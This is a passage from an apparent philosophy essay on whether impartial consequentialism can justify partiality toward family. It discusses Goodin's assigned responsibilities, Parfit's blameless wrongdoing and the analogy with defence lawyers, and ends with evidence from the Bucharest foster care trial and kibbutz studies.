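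The devices are unrealistic, but they illustrate a common objection, which the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship". If people adopt a rule for the good it does, why should they follow it when they can see that breaking it would do more good? Railton objects on similar grounds to following the best rules "though the heavens fall". The objection doesn't apply to his own view, because he thinks breaking a useful rule is right whenever it actually does the most good. He adds only that people with firm commitments will sometimes miss such chances.

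Hooker has to reply differently. His code includes a rule that requires people to prevent disasters even when this means breaking other rules. He answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that he accepts rule consequentialism because it fits our considered moral convictions and ties them together better than its rivals do, not because he starts from the aim of maximising the good. This is a respectable reply, but someone who thinks that only impartial utility ultimately matters cannot use it. A utilitarian of that kind has to agree with Railton that the act was wrong, or explain why a rule should bind her when breaking it would better serve its purpose.

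### Responsibilities that society assigns

In Jackson's comparison, a police commander divides a crowd among his officers so that together they look after all of it. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, bases his account of special obligations on this idea and calls them "distributed general duties". Everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, but people often fulfil them more effectively if each takes responsibility for a portion of the task.

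Goodin imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer in trouble. If they all tried to help, they would get in one another's way and several people might drown. If there is a lifeguard, everyone's general duty to save the swimmer falls on her as a special duty. The authorities may have chosen her because she swims well, but Goodin thinks her responsibility comes entirely from the appointment, not from the reasons for it. Unless she is grossly incompetent, even a stronger swimmer should usually stay out of her way.

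Hospital patients likewise do better if each has a particular doctor than if every doctor divides her time equally among all of them. This is partly because a doctor has to know a good deal about a patient before she can help him at all. Goodin also mentions processes that seem to require each person to have a particular champion, such as a child's psychological development and, less obviously, a legal system in which lawyers argue for opposing sides.

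Roles can therefore support loyalty more firmly than Jackson's estimates do. A doctor doesn't leave her assigned patients each morning to look for needier ones, because the hospital works only if doctors stay with their patients. If patients are badly assigned, the remedy is to ask the hospital to change the assignments, which is a separate decision from how to treat the next patient.

Goodin, who writes mainly about citizenship, argues that special duties do more than give extra weight to the people we are close to. A state may conscript its own citizens and tax them when they live abroad, but it may not do either to foreigners living abroad. In these respects it has to treat outsiders *better*. Parenthood seems similar. A mother may send her own son to bed or take away his phone, but doing so to the boy next door would be interfering. This makes more sense if she has been given the job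 of bringing up her son than if his interests merely count for more with her.

General duties remain after society has assigned the special ones. Suppose a clerical error leaves an acutely ill patient off every doctor's list. Goodin says that he becomes the "residual responsibility" of the whole medical staff, because the general duty that justified the lists still applies to him. Goodin thinks the same of refugees. All states together, rather than any one in particular, have a duty to give them a home, and no state may press its own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no state to protect them. Everyone also needs a protector with the means to protect them, so states with many people to look after and few resources have a claim to more resources. Goodin concludes that in the present world it is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to put our compatriots first.

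*The Special Obligations Objection* applies the idea of assigned responsibility to children. Parents may concentrate on their own children because other parents are looking after the rest. When it becomes clear that orphans, refugees or abused children have nobody, their equal moral status requires others to seek a remedy. This answers the complaint that partiality favours children with two rich parents over children with only an exhausted aunt. Assigned responsibility justifies the rich parents' attention to their own child as part of a system that must also provide for the others.

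Some people would find this too demanding, and others would think it leads to strange results. Goodin considers well-off Swedes who know that the welfare state will feed their children if they do not. They might seem to have a reason to send all the family's food to people who would otherwise starve. He answers that one of our more important duties to the unprotected is to organise political action so that the community as a whole helps them, and that we do not necessarily have to provide all the help ourselves. This seems sensible as a general policy, but it doesn't show that the Swedes would do less good by sending the food, which is what matters to a strict act utilitarian.

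The model also fits parenthood better than friendship. Law and custom assign children to parents, but nobody assigns us our friends, and a lonely man has no obvious claim that somebody should befriend him. Even for parents, Goodin's account implies that the duty would move if society found a better arrangement. If communal nurseries raised happier children, a mother would have no deeper claim to care for her own. Partialists will say that this leaves out what matters most about being someone's mother.

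### The parent who saves her own child

The case of a parent who can save either her own child or five others is harder for all these accounts than the Bloggs case. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which Clare saves her child instead of several strangers, and calls her act *blameless wrongdoing*. Clare's love for her child is among the best motives she could have by the impartial standard, so it would have been wrong for her to get rid of it. That love leads her to do something she believes will make the outcome much worse, so her act is wrong. But she does not deserve blame for it, and she should not feel remorse or resolve to behave differently next time.

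One might object that Clare could have kept her love for her child and still saved the strangers, because saving her child was a separate and voluntary act. Parfit's Clare answers that she would have acted differently only if her motives had been different. Ideally, parental love would switch off whenever more lives were at stake and come back on afterwards, but people cannot control their love that precisely. Nor could she have stopped loving her child on learning of the danger, since such a deep motive takes a long time to change and the strangers would have been dead by then.

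A rough calculation shows why a utilitarian might still endorse her love. Suppose a parent's devotion adds 1,000 units of well-being over a childhood, and saving five children instead of one would add 200,000. Suppose also that devoted parents would save their own child, while other parents would save the five. If one parent in a million ever faces the choice, devotion has an expected loss of 0.2 units. It would do more harm than good only if more than one parent in 200 faced such a choice. The calculation would look quite different for choices parents make every week, such as whether to pay for music lessons.

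Parfit argues that a disposition we ought to have can lead us to act wrongly, so acting on Clare's love could be wrong even if she ought to have it. Suppose a criminal will kill my children unless I let him film me doing something obscene. I know that he will later use the film to blackmail me into helping with minor crimes, and that I will give in to save my career. I ought to let him make the film, although this will dispose me to help him. But when I later help him merely to save my career, I act wrongly.

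A critic may also object that, on this view, Clare cannot avoid acting wrongly, since it would be wrong to become a pure do-gooder, and if she remains a loving mother she will sometimes act wrongly. Clare can reply that she can always avoid blameworthy acts, and that this is the most plausible part of the idea that "ought" implies "can".

Railton would describe the parent's act much as he describes Juan's trip, as a wrong act that came from a character she may have been right to have. Since he judges acts by their actual results, her ignorance would not make the act right either. He treats when to blame people as a separate question.

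Hare would say that critical thinking favours saving the five, provided that the mother has not manipulated the figures and that nothing else is at stake. But she also has a sound principle that parents should protect their children, and in a fire she has no time to think critically. If she saved the five, Hare would expect her to feel something much worse than regret. He discusses the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which a naval commander drops depth charges on an enemy submarine although they will kill survivors in the water. The commander believes that he ought to do it but is in anguish, and we would think worse of him if he were not.

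On Hooker's theory, whether the parent did anything wrong depends on the ideal code. A rule that required parents to let their own children die whenever this would save more lives would be very hard to teach, and people who had internalised it might be colder parents from day to day. If the code therefore permits her to save her child, she did nothing wrong and there is nothing to excuse. Hooker can also explain options in this way, since the best code might leave her free to choose. But the rule about preventing disasters would require her to save the others if there were enough of them, and it is not clear whether five would be enough.

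Many people would prefer Hooker's verdict, because they do not think the parent did something wrong and then escaped blame. Parfit suggests the difference may matter less than it seems. People who reject consequentialism agree with him that Clare does not deserve blame and is not a bad person, so perhaps they should not mind hearing that her act was wrong if none of the usual consequences follow. Still, somebody who asks beforehand what she ought to do will get different answers. Under Railton's criterion, she ought to save the five, even if he does not expect her to.

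### Whether the theory has to stay secret

Clare has to believe that she acted wrongly and also that she should feel no remorse. Parfit considers whether people who often thought like this would stop taking morality seriously. If so, it might be better for parents simply to believe that saving their own child is right. Consequentialism would then be *self-effacing*, meaning that by its own standard people ought to believe a different theory. If a few people should go on believing it while keeping it from everyone else, it would also be *esoteric*.

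Sidgwick accepted that this might be so. He even thought it expedient that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". Bernard Williams called such views "Government House" consequentialism, since an enlightened few would manage everyone else's beliefs as colonial officials managed the people they ruled. Parfit remarks that Sidgwick regretted his conclusion but did not think his regret was a reason to doubt it.

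Parfit thinks it unlikely that everyone should give up the theory. If we all persuaded ourselves to believe some improved version of common-sense morality and forgot why we had done so, we would have no reason to revise it if conditions changed and it increased the risk of nuclear war. At least a few people would need to remember why the rest had changed their beliefs. He also doubts that people would lose respect for morality, because the usual link between wrongdoing and blame would hold in most other cases.

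Railton argues that consequentialism could in principle be true even if its followers had reason to keep it secret. He imagines a demon that punishes humanity terribly unless people think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert everyone to Kantianism, themselves included, but this would not make Kantianism true. Some philosophers, including John Rawls, hold that a moral theory is acceptable only if people could publicly acknowledge it. Railton replies that this begs the question, since it exempts spreading a theory from the assessment that consequentialists apply to every other act. His reply is consistent, but it will not reassure people who object to others managing their moral beliefs.

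A better reply is that norms of partiality seldom need secrecy. Nearly everybody is meant to internalise Hooker's code, so it can hardly be known only to an elite. Goodin's roles are public too, and a doctor does not neglect her patients when she learns why the hospital assigned them to her. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin recommends that officials apply utilitarian reasoning openly and directly to public policy, while private individuals mostly rely on rules and traits of character that have a utilitarian justification. This division does not require officials to hide their reasons. Knowing the justification may disturb love more than it disturbs a doctor's care, but Juan explains his view of marriage to his friend, and Railton sees no need to suppose that Linda would be sad to overhear it.

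## The comparison with the right to legal defence

Like the hospital doctor, a defence lawyer stays loyal even though she knows the reason for her role. She favours one person, who may have done something terrible, within an institution meant to treat everyone alike. This makes her a useful example for people who think partiality is derived from impartial value, and Goodin mentions her in his account of assigned responsibilities. If the impartial purpose of a court can justify her loyalty, perhaps impartial utility can justify a mother's devotion to her son in a similar way.

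### The argument from the courtroom to the family

Suppose that Ruth is defending a man on a charge of burgling an elderly couple's house. She believes that he did it. She tests the prosecution's evidence as hard as she can anyway, and she doesn't volunteer facts that would hurt him. The argument by analogy goes roughly like this:

1. Ruth ought to favour her client, even though she thinks he is guilty.
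2. The court's aim is impartial. It should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and apply the same law to everybody.
3. Ruth ought to favour her client because courts achieve this aim better when every defendant has a lawyer on his side.
4. So an impartial aim can justify a partial role.
5. Impartial utility is also an impartial aim, and people's lives go better overall when each of them has somebody who is especially on their side.
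6. So impartial utility can justify the partial roles of parent, relative and friend.

AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, compares a trial to a football match. A match is most exciting when the players try to win, and they would probably spoil it if they tried to make it exciting instead. Likewise, someone who wants fair verdicts can, for that reason, want lawyers who try to win.

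This doesn't show that people do better when each has someone especially on their side, because courts might need partisans for reasons that have nothing to do with families. The argument also goes from justifying a role to justifying what people do in it, but someone could approve of defence lawyers in general and still think Ruth should not have said what she said to a particular witness.

### Wasserstrom and Fried

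Philosophers began to discuss lawyers' loyalty seriously in the 1970s. In *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, Luban and Wendel call this period the "First Wave" of theoretical writing on legal ethics and say it concentrated on conflicts between ordinary morality and the morality of the lawyer's role. Two of its founders, Richard Wasserstrom and Charles Fried, compared the lawyer's loyalty with the loyalty between people who are close to each other, but they used the comparison in opposite ways.

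In a 1975 article, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wasserstrom, “Lawyers as Professionals”*, Wasserstrom wrote that lawyers engage in "role-differentiated behavior", meaning that their role often makes it appropriate to put aside considerations, including moral ones, that would otherwise matter a great deal. Parenthood is one of his examples. According to Wu (2025), in *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers*, he thought that a person dividing assets among children she did not know would have to consider very different things if her own children were among them. Parents may give their own children's interests more weight than those of needier children, and perhaps they must.

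Wasserstrom did not take this as proof that such roles are acceptable, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who defends them. The usual defence of lawyers is that they belong to a complex institution that works well only if people keep to their roles. If lawyers refused to help defendants they thought guilty, their private opinions would replace the public judgement of the judge and jury. If they refused to help with lawful projects they disliked, their views would replace those of the elected legislature, which would amount to rule by lawyers.

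Wasserstrom accepted this defence for criminal cases. A defendant may lose his liberty, the state has vast resources to prosecute him, and one might doubt whether punishment is right even when he is guilty. Wasserstrom was sceptical about other legal work. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the examples of a lawyer who helps a client disinherit her children for opposing a war, and one who helps a rich client use a tax loophole that the lawyer disapproves of. Nobody risks prison in these cases, and the defence depends on great confidence in the institution.

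Most partiality within families looks more like the tax case than the burglary case. When Nadia spends money on her son that would have done Owen's daughter more good, she isn't protecting him from a powerful opponent. So Wasserstrom's reasons for accepting the loyalty of criminal defence lawyers do not apply to her. They fit better when a parent deals with a large organisation on a child's behalf, for instance when a school wants to expel the child or a hospital wants to send the child home too early.

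Nearly everyone accepts that we may give our friends more of our time and concern than a fair distribution would allow, and Fried's *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976) says we are "entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" for whomever we choose. Fried described the lawyer as a special-purpose friend who adopts the client's interests as her own within the legal system, and whose loyalty is acceptable because friendship is. He denied that this was a rule-utilitarian argument, and Munzer's *Persons and Consequences* (1979) describes utilitarianism as the chief target of his later book, *Right and Wrong*. In that book, Fried claims that people in certain roles may sometimes give more to their patients, clients or friends than fairness or utility would allow. He also holds that we must not do wrong even to prevent other people from doing more and greater wrongs, so he would presumably tell Maria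 not to neglect her daughter, however many other parents she could reform by doing so.

Fried's argument takes partiality towards friends for granted, so it doesn't help someone who thinks partiality is derived. Combining it with the argument from the courtroom to the family would be circular. If the lawyer's loyalty is acceptable because it is like a friend's, we can't then justify the friend's loyalty by saying it is like the lawyer's.

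Huemer (2017), in *Devil's Advocates*, also questions the comparison with friendship, agreeing with earlier critics that there is something strange about a friend who becomes one instantly for a fee. He thinks a close relationship may entitle someone to favour a particular person, but finds it implausible that being hired to help someone escape justice could do so.

Wu defends lawyers differently, by appealing to W. D. Ross's theory that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindnesses and doing good. No formula ranks them, so we have to judge which matters most in each case. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise if she passes a man who has been shot in the leg. Wu concludes that, if ordinary morality is like this, lawyers who favour their clients are still acting within it. A partialist could say much the same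 about parents. On that view, lawyers and parents would be alike in having a duty of loyalty among their other duties, and that duty would not have to serve an impartial aim.

### Why a court might want partisans

A utilitarian who wants to use Ruth as an example needs some reason to think that partisan lawyers help courts reach correct verdicts. Lon Fuller and John Randall offered one in 1958, in a report for the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. They worried about judges who have to investigate a case as well as decide it. Early on, such a judge is likely to think she recognises a familiar pattern. After that she will tend to notice the evidence that fits and lose interest in the rest, without being aware of any prejudice. If two lawyers present opposing cases, she has to keep the question open until she has heard both.

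Fuller gave a related reason elsewhere, which Agmon (2020), in *Undercutting Justice*, calls the "division of labour" argument. To understand a case fully, a judge without advocates would have to identify with each side in turn, strongly enough to produce the best arguments for it, then become neutral again and distrust those arguments. Fuller thought that hardly anyone could do this, and that it is therefore better for two people to each identify with one side and a third to judge. Agmon distinguishes this from an "invisible hand" argument, in which each side pursues its own interest, the biases cancel out, and the judge ends up with the best case for each side.

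John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested the claim about premature judgement in an experiment published in 1972. They led some participants to expect a particular answer to a legal case before hearing the evidence. The participants then heard the same facts either from one neutral presenter or from two presenters who took opposite sides. The expectation had less effect on those who heard opposing presenters, as Fuller would have predicted.

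The same researchers found a drawback the following year. Law students played lawyers who could buy evidence. Those representing the weaker side collected more evidence than neutral investigators did, so the evidence that reached the decision-maker made that side look stronger than it was. In a criminal trial, many people would accept some such distortion because they think convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. It is harder to see why anyone would want it when two families are competing for a school place.

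In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Dewatripont and Tirole gave a different argument for partisans, based on effort. Suppose that an official has to decide whether to close a road, widen it or leave it alone. (The example and figures are invented, but the reasoning follows their model.) There may be evidence for closing it and evidence for widening it. Looking for either kind takes an investigator 3 units of effort and has a 25 per cent chance of success. If evidence turns up for only one change, the official makes that change. If it turns up for both or neither, she leaves the road alone. She can't see how hard anyone has looked, so she has to pay investigators according to her decision.

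First, imagine that she hires one person to look for both kinds of evidence and promises him a bonus if she changes the road. She can't sensibly pay him for leaving it alone, because he could earn that money by staying at home. If he makes one search, he has a 25 per cent chance of the bonus. A second search wins him the bonus if the first fails and the second succeeds, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. But it loses him the bonus if both succeed, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and this has a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. So the second search raises his chance of a bonus by only 0.125, and it is worth his while only if the bonus is at least 3 ÷ 0.125 = 24.

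Now suppose she hires two advocates, one of whom gets a bonus only if she closes the road and the other only if she widens it. Each gets his bonus if his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A bonus of 3 ÷ 0.1875 = 16 is enough to make each advocate search.

| Arrangement | Bonus needed | Chance that the official pays a bonus | Expected pay | Cost of the effort |
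|---|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator for both sides | 24 | 0.375 | 9 | 6 |
| Two advocates | 16 | 0.375 | 6 | 6 |

The official gets the same information either way, but the advocates cost her a third less. If each search had a 50 per cent chance of success, the difference would be greater. The single investigator's second search would then be as likely to lose him the bonus as to win it, so no bonus would persuade him to make it. If he found evidence on both sides, he would also have a motive to hide some of it. Advocates may hide evidence too, but each has an opponent trying to find it.

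A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, adds that it is cheaper to hire people who are already partisan than people who are impartial, especially as advocates. This result is attractive when applied to families, because parents are already partisan and nobody has to hire them. A mother may spend weeks finding out why her son can't read and then take her findings to his school. If other parents do the same, the school will know far more about its pupils than its teachers could have found out themselves. But the official in the model benefits from advocates because she uses their information to make a decision. If the mother instead spends the money on a private tutor, she no longer supplies information to anyone. So the model supports parents who speak up for their children much better than it supports parents who simply spend more on them.

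### When one side has a weaker advocate

These arguments assume that the advocates are reasonably good and reasonably well matched. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from murder trials in Philadelphia. Lawyers and clients usually choose one another, so a lawyer who wins more often may just have had easier cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by using a local rule. From April 1993, the city gave every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Since the assignment depended only on a defendant's place in the queue, the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

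Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants whom the city charged between 1994 and 2005. Because some defendants later changed lawyers, the researchers based their estimates on the original assignment. Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 per cent, the probability of a life sentence by 62 per cent and the expected time in prison by 24 per cent. There was no difference in the total number of charges on which courts found defendants guilty. When Anderson and Heaton analysed the same data with the methods of earlier studies, which had not used random assignment, they found much smaller effects.

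The public defenders had salaries, worked in teams of two with investigators, and had some funds of their own for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for that money, and they received a flat preparation fee of $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. In a set of comparable federal cases, where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but did not have permission to, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours on preparation. An appointed lawyer in Philadelphia who spent that long preparing a case for $2,000 would have earned less than $5 an hour.

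The study doesn't show which verdicts were correct, so some of the public defenders' extra successes may have been acquittals of guilty people. But a court that reliably reached the right verdict would not have treated the two groups so differently. Every defendant had a lawyer on his side, but four out of five seem to have received much less help from theirs than they should have.

Agmon argues that such differences undermine the usual case for adversarial courts. If two poor people face each other with bad lawyers, neither has an unfair advantage, but the judge hears two bad arguments and may decide little better than by chance. If a rich person faces a poor one, the judge hears one good argument and one bad one, and their biases do not cancel out. She could try to compensate by arguing the poor person's case in her own head, but then she would be doing an advocate's job as well as a judge's,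 which Fuller thought nobody could do. Agmon concludes that adversarial courts need lawyers who are good enough to make each side's case and roughly equal in quality, and that courts generally lack both. More precisely, people need an equal *opportunity* to have such lawyers, since even a good lawyer can make mistakes.

Agmon thinks that criminal trials meet these conditions no better than civil ones do. He argues that it matters if a prosecutor has more resources than a poor defendant, even though the prosecutor's job is to seek justice and not just to win. If we relied on the prosecutor to be fair, we would leave the defendant's fate to the goodwill of the state's lawyer, when the point of giving the defendant an advocate was to protect him from the state.

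### Whether the system excuses the individual lawyer

Even when a court has good, well-matched lawyers, it does not follow that everything they do for their clients is right. David Luban called the claim that it does follow the "adversary system excuse" and attacked it in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). According to Wasserman's review of the book, *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (1990), Luban thinks full partisanship is justified only in criminal defence, and perhaps when a poor or vulnerable person faces an institution as powerful as a state. In those cases, the lawyer's zeal makes the contest more even. In ordinary civil cases, Luban thinks the adversary system is acceptable only because nobody has found a better way of settling disputes in a society like the United States.

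Luban thinks a lawyer can sometimes justify an otherwise objectionable act by appealing to her role. To do so, she has to show that the institution is good, that it needs her role, that the role needs a certain obligation, and that the obligation requires the act.

In one of his examples, a logistics officer for a charity that takes food to famine victims needs to borrow trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending a man to commit a murder, and he tells her that she won't get the trucks if the victim escapes. If she keeps quiet, she can at least say that her silence was necessary to get the trucks, which were necessary to deliver food that saved many lives. An anthropologist who kept quiet to protect her research in the same village could not justify her silence this way, because knowledge about the village isn't worth a life.

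Luban applies the same reasoning to the Lake Pleasant case. A man on trial for murder told his lawyers about two other teenage victims, whom the authorities still listed as missing. The lawyers kept his secret even though the victims' families still hoped their children were alive. Luban defends the lawyers, arguing that confidentiality is essential to criminal defence, which protects people against the state.

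Wasserman objects that the two cases are less alike than they look. The logistics officer's silence gets her the trucks, whereas the lawyers' silence is necessary only for obeying a rule that requires silence. Defendants would stop trusting lawyers who revealed secrets whenever they thought it would do good. But these lawyers might have tipped off the police without their client ever suspecting them, and a single breach would hardly have weakened the protection of defendants in general.

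Bloggs faces the same difficulty. He can say that parenthood is a good institution, that it needs parents who favour their own children, and that giving his child the $100 is a way of favouring her. But parenthood would survive if he gave the money to the stranger. Utilitarians can answer as Railton does about Juan's trip, or as Hooker does about rules. Wasserman's objection suggests that we need one of these replies for lawyers too, so the comparison with lawyers can't settle which reply is right.

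William Simon, another critic of the standard view, thinks that Luban concedes too much even in criminal cases. He argues that the picture of a lonely defendant facing an all-powerful state is often misleading, because the prosecutor may be overworked and have little time for the case. In *The Practice of Justice* (1998), he proposes that lawyers should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the particular case. Lawyers would then pursue justice much as Jackson's agent pursues expected value.

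Huemer is harsher than either of them. He imagines that Sally has become close friends with Joe, who confesses to her that he has murdered six people. Joe won't turn himself in or promise to stop. Sally keeps his secret and gives him useful advice about avoiding the police. Hardly anyone would defend her, although she is Joe's friend in a fuller sense than a lawyer ever is. If Joe also pays her $20,000, that makes things worse. Huemer agrees that loyalty entitles people to disregard impartial justice in small matters. For example, you should not call a traffic warden to make sure your friend gets a parking ticket. But he thinks the entitlement is quite limited.

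A lawyer's conduct isn't justified just because the job involves it, since a hit man's job involves murder. The job has to be part of a system that does good overall. Huemer grants that this is the main argument, and he has two replies. The first is that a lawyer can sometimes tell that the system is about to fail, for example because she has heard a confession that the prosecutor knows nothing about, or because she is much better than her opponent. The second is that lawyers have never shown that the system works better with unlimited loyalty than with a rule that lawyers pursue their clients' interests only as far as they believe justice allows.

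Under that rule, lawyers could still do a lot for guilty clients. Barbara Babcock defended a woman who faced a mandatory 20 years for possessing heroin, and won an acquittal on a thin defence of mental illness although she knew her client was guilty. Huemer approves, because he thinks 20 years would have been a much greater injustice than letting her go. He also thinks it right to seek an acquittal for someone who is 75 per cent likely to be guilty, since convicting an innocent person is so much worse than acquitting a guilty one. He objects to lawyers disregarding justice altogether.

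One worry is that innocent people who look guilty would be unable to find a lawyer. Huemer considers this far-fetched, because a defendant's failure to find a single lawyer who thought he might be innocent would be better evidence of his guilt than a jury's verdict is. But this seems to assume that defendants can keep approaching lawyers until one believes them. According to Anderson and Heaton, about 95 per cent of murder defendants in Philadelphia could not afford to hire their own lawyer. If an appointed lawyer decided early on that her client was guilty and then defended him only against excessive punishment, she would be making the premature judgement that Fuller and Randall feared, and nobody else in court would have the job of correcting it.

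This is probably the best reason to think lawyers should not act on their own estimates of guilt, and it concerns who makes the decision. Ruth can leave the question of guilt to the judge and jury because they will answer it anyway, after hearing from someone who disagrees with her.

### Where families differ from courts

Nobody in ordinary family life is in a defence lawyer's position. When Nadia pays for her son's music lessons, no one speaks up for Owen's daughter at a hearing, and no judge decides which child should have the money. Nadia's decision is final. If she ignores the other child's interests, usually nobody else will consider them, so she can't excuse herself by saying that weighing them is someone else's job.

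Critics of the lawyer's excuse often worry about people outside the case. The opposing side in a trial has its own lawyer, at least in theory, but AskPhilosophers points out that a lawyer's tactics may hurt innocent third parties, who have no lawyer. Strangers who miss out because of someone's partiality nearly always have no one to argue for them either. The stranger in Bloggs's case does not know that Bloggs is thinking of giving him $100, so he cannot argue for it himself.

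Another difference favours families. *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals* (Lee, 2010) quotes Wasserstrom's remark that trying to cure disease is good in itself, but trying to win every lawsuit is not. Parents are more like doctors in this respect. If a court never reached a verdict, Ruth's efforts for the burglar would have been pointless. When a father reads to his daughter every night, each evening is already worth something, without anyone having to turn the results into a good outcome. A utilitarian can count that benefit directly, and the court system does not help to explain it. The comparison with lawyers is most useful when favouring one person takes something away from another, because those are the cases in which a court needs its judge and rules.

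Lawyers also work under limits. They may not lie to the court, help a witness commit perjury or introduce evidence they know to be false. Huemer thinks these limits are too loose, because lawyers may mislead a court without lying to it. During his trial in 1840, François Courvoisier confessed to his lawyer, Charles Phillips, who continued the defence and hinted that a truthful witness might have been involved in the crime. Most people apply similar limits to parents. A mother may help her son prepare for a job interview, but she may not bribe the interviewer or spread rumours about the other candidates. If derived partiality works as it does in court, these limits are part of what justifies her loyalty, and parents who ignore them can't defend their actions by appealing to the general usefulness of parental devotion.

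Agmon's two conditions are harder for families to meet. A child whose parents are ill or absent may have nobody on their side, as the defenders of assigned responsibility recognise. Even if every child had a devoted parent, some parents would have far more money, time and knowledge than others. The same kind of inequality prevents the biases from cancelling out in a trial between a rich person and a poor one. Agmon borrows a comparison from Brian Barry, who observed that a fair boxing match requires boxers of roughly the same weight as well as a rule against putting lead in the gloves. Similarly, two parents may both compete honestly for a place at a good school, but one may still have a large advantage.

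How much a utilitarian should care about the difference in weight depends on what is at stake. She does not object to inequality as such, and a bedtime story for a child with two rich parents does not make an orphan worse off. But it matters a great deal to her if the orphan has nobody, just as it did when a patient had no visitors. She will also mind inequality when families compete for a fixed number of places, because extra effort by one family then mostly moves a benefit from one child to another, who may gain less from it.

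The courtroom shows that an impartial aim can support a partial role, but a lawyer's role has this support only as part of a larger arrangement. The corresponding arrangement for families would give every child a competent person to look after him, forbid parents to use certain means of advancing their children's interests, and include some body that takes account of everyone and can overrule or make up for what parents do. Schools that admit pupils by lottery, child protection agencies and taxes that pay for other people's children each serve some of these functions. A mother who justifies her devotion by comparing herself to a defence lawyer has reason to support such institutions, even when they prevent her from getting her son a place he would otherwise have had.

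## How much partiality the outcomes support

If a mother defends her devotion to her children by its results, evidence could refute her. For her to be right, children must do better when particular adults devote themselves to them, and people in general must do better when those adults also put their own families first with money, jobs and favours. Researchers have tested the first claim fairly well. The evidence on the second is thinner, and a good deal of it counts against her.

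### Children without a family

The best evidence about care comes from Romania, where many abandoned children used to grow up in institutions. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is still the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. According to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, researchers screened 187 young children in six institutions, excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, and assigned the other 136 by drawing their identifiers from a hat. Half went to foster families, at an average age of nearly two, and the rest received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. Romanian officials made all later decisions about where the children lived, and by the age of 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had joined a family too.

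Averaged over follow-ups from infancy to the age of 18, the children assigned to foster care scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on IQ tests and 0.28 higher on physical growth. They scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom turns to anyone for comfort. The researchers found no significant overall difference in attention problems or disruptive behaviour. Because so many of the comparison children later joined families, these figures probably understate the benefit of growing up in a family rather than entirely in an institution.

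At about age 22, however, the participants assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the others, although the researchers had expected them to be healthier (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*). *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of the evidence, also rates six reports from the trial as raising "some concerns" about bias.

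A much larger body of weaker evidence supports the main finding. *Institutionalisation and deinstitutionalisation of children 1* (Van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, 2020) combined 308 studies from the previous 65 years. On cognitive tests, children in institutions were on average 0.81 standard deviations behind the comparison children, so about four in five scored below the comparison average. 24 per cent were securely attached to their closest caregiver, compared with 62 per cent of children in ordinary families. Most of these studies are observational, and children who enter institutions may already have had more problems. But those who stayed longer had larger delays, and a randomised trial found a difference in the same direction, so prior problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

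The foster parents in Bucharest had answered advertisements, received a salary and had support from social workers, and the project encouraged them to commit themselves psychologically to the child. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving every child a committed adult, but it does not show that this adult has to be a biological parent. It also cannot separate the effect of commitment from the effect of having more of an adult's time, because an institution offers a child little of either. All of this is compatible with Goodin's view.

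The trial also did not test whether parents should spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere. If anything, the benefits of family care found in the research on institutions are a reason to help pay for such care for other people's children. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 to 6 million children in institutions worldwide in 2015. Studies show that 80 to 90 per cent of children in institutions have a living parent. Poverty is often the stated reason for placing them there, though most poor families never place a child in an institution. Family care is also cheaper. In Bulgaria, foster care cost €1,907 per child a year, compared with €14,837 for a place in an infant home.

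### Communal sleeping in the kibbutzim

On Goodin's account, a mother would lose her special responsibility if communal nurseries raised happier children. Israel's kibbutzim, cooperative villages of several hundred people, tried something close to such nurseries. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) reviews seventy years of their child care. The founders wanted to free women from child care, discourage individualism and keep infants safe, so they put the children in the only brick building while the adults lived in tents. Children ate, played and slept in a children's house, and spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents. At night, two watchwomen, who changed every week, looked after every child under 12 in the kibbutz by making rounds and listening over intercoms. A survey of 183 societies found none in which infants slept away from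 their parents.

Most kibbutzim eventually let children sleep at home but kept the daytime arrangements, so researchers could compare the two systems. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 who slept at home, all aged 14 to 22 months. Both groups spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in an infants' house. The researchers used the Strange Situation, a standard test in which a mother twice leaves her infant for three minutes and observers record how the infant behaves when she returns. They classified 20 of the 25 home sleepers (80 per cent) as securely attached, compared with 11 of the 23 communal sleepers (48 per cent).

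The study was not randomised, and 48 infants are too few for a precise estimate. However, the two groups were similar in temperament, quality of daytime care and how their mothers played with them. The researchers attribute the result to inconsistent care, as the infants had responsive mothers by day and near-strangers at night. The daytime group care seems to have done no harm. Aviezer and colleagues conclude that good care by several people need not interfere with close relationships between parents and children.

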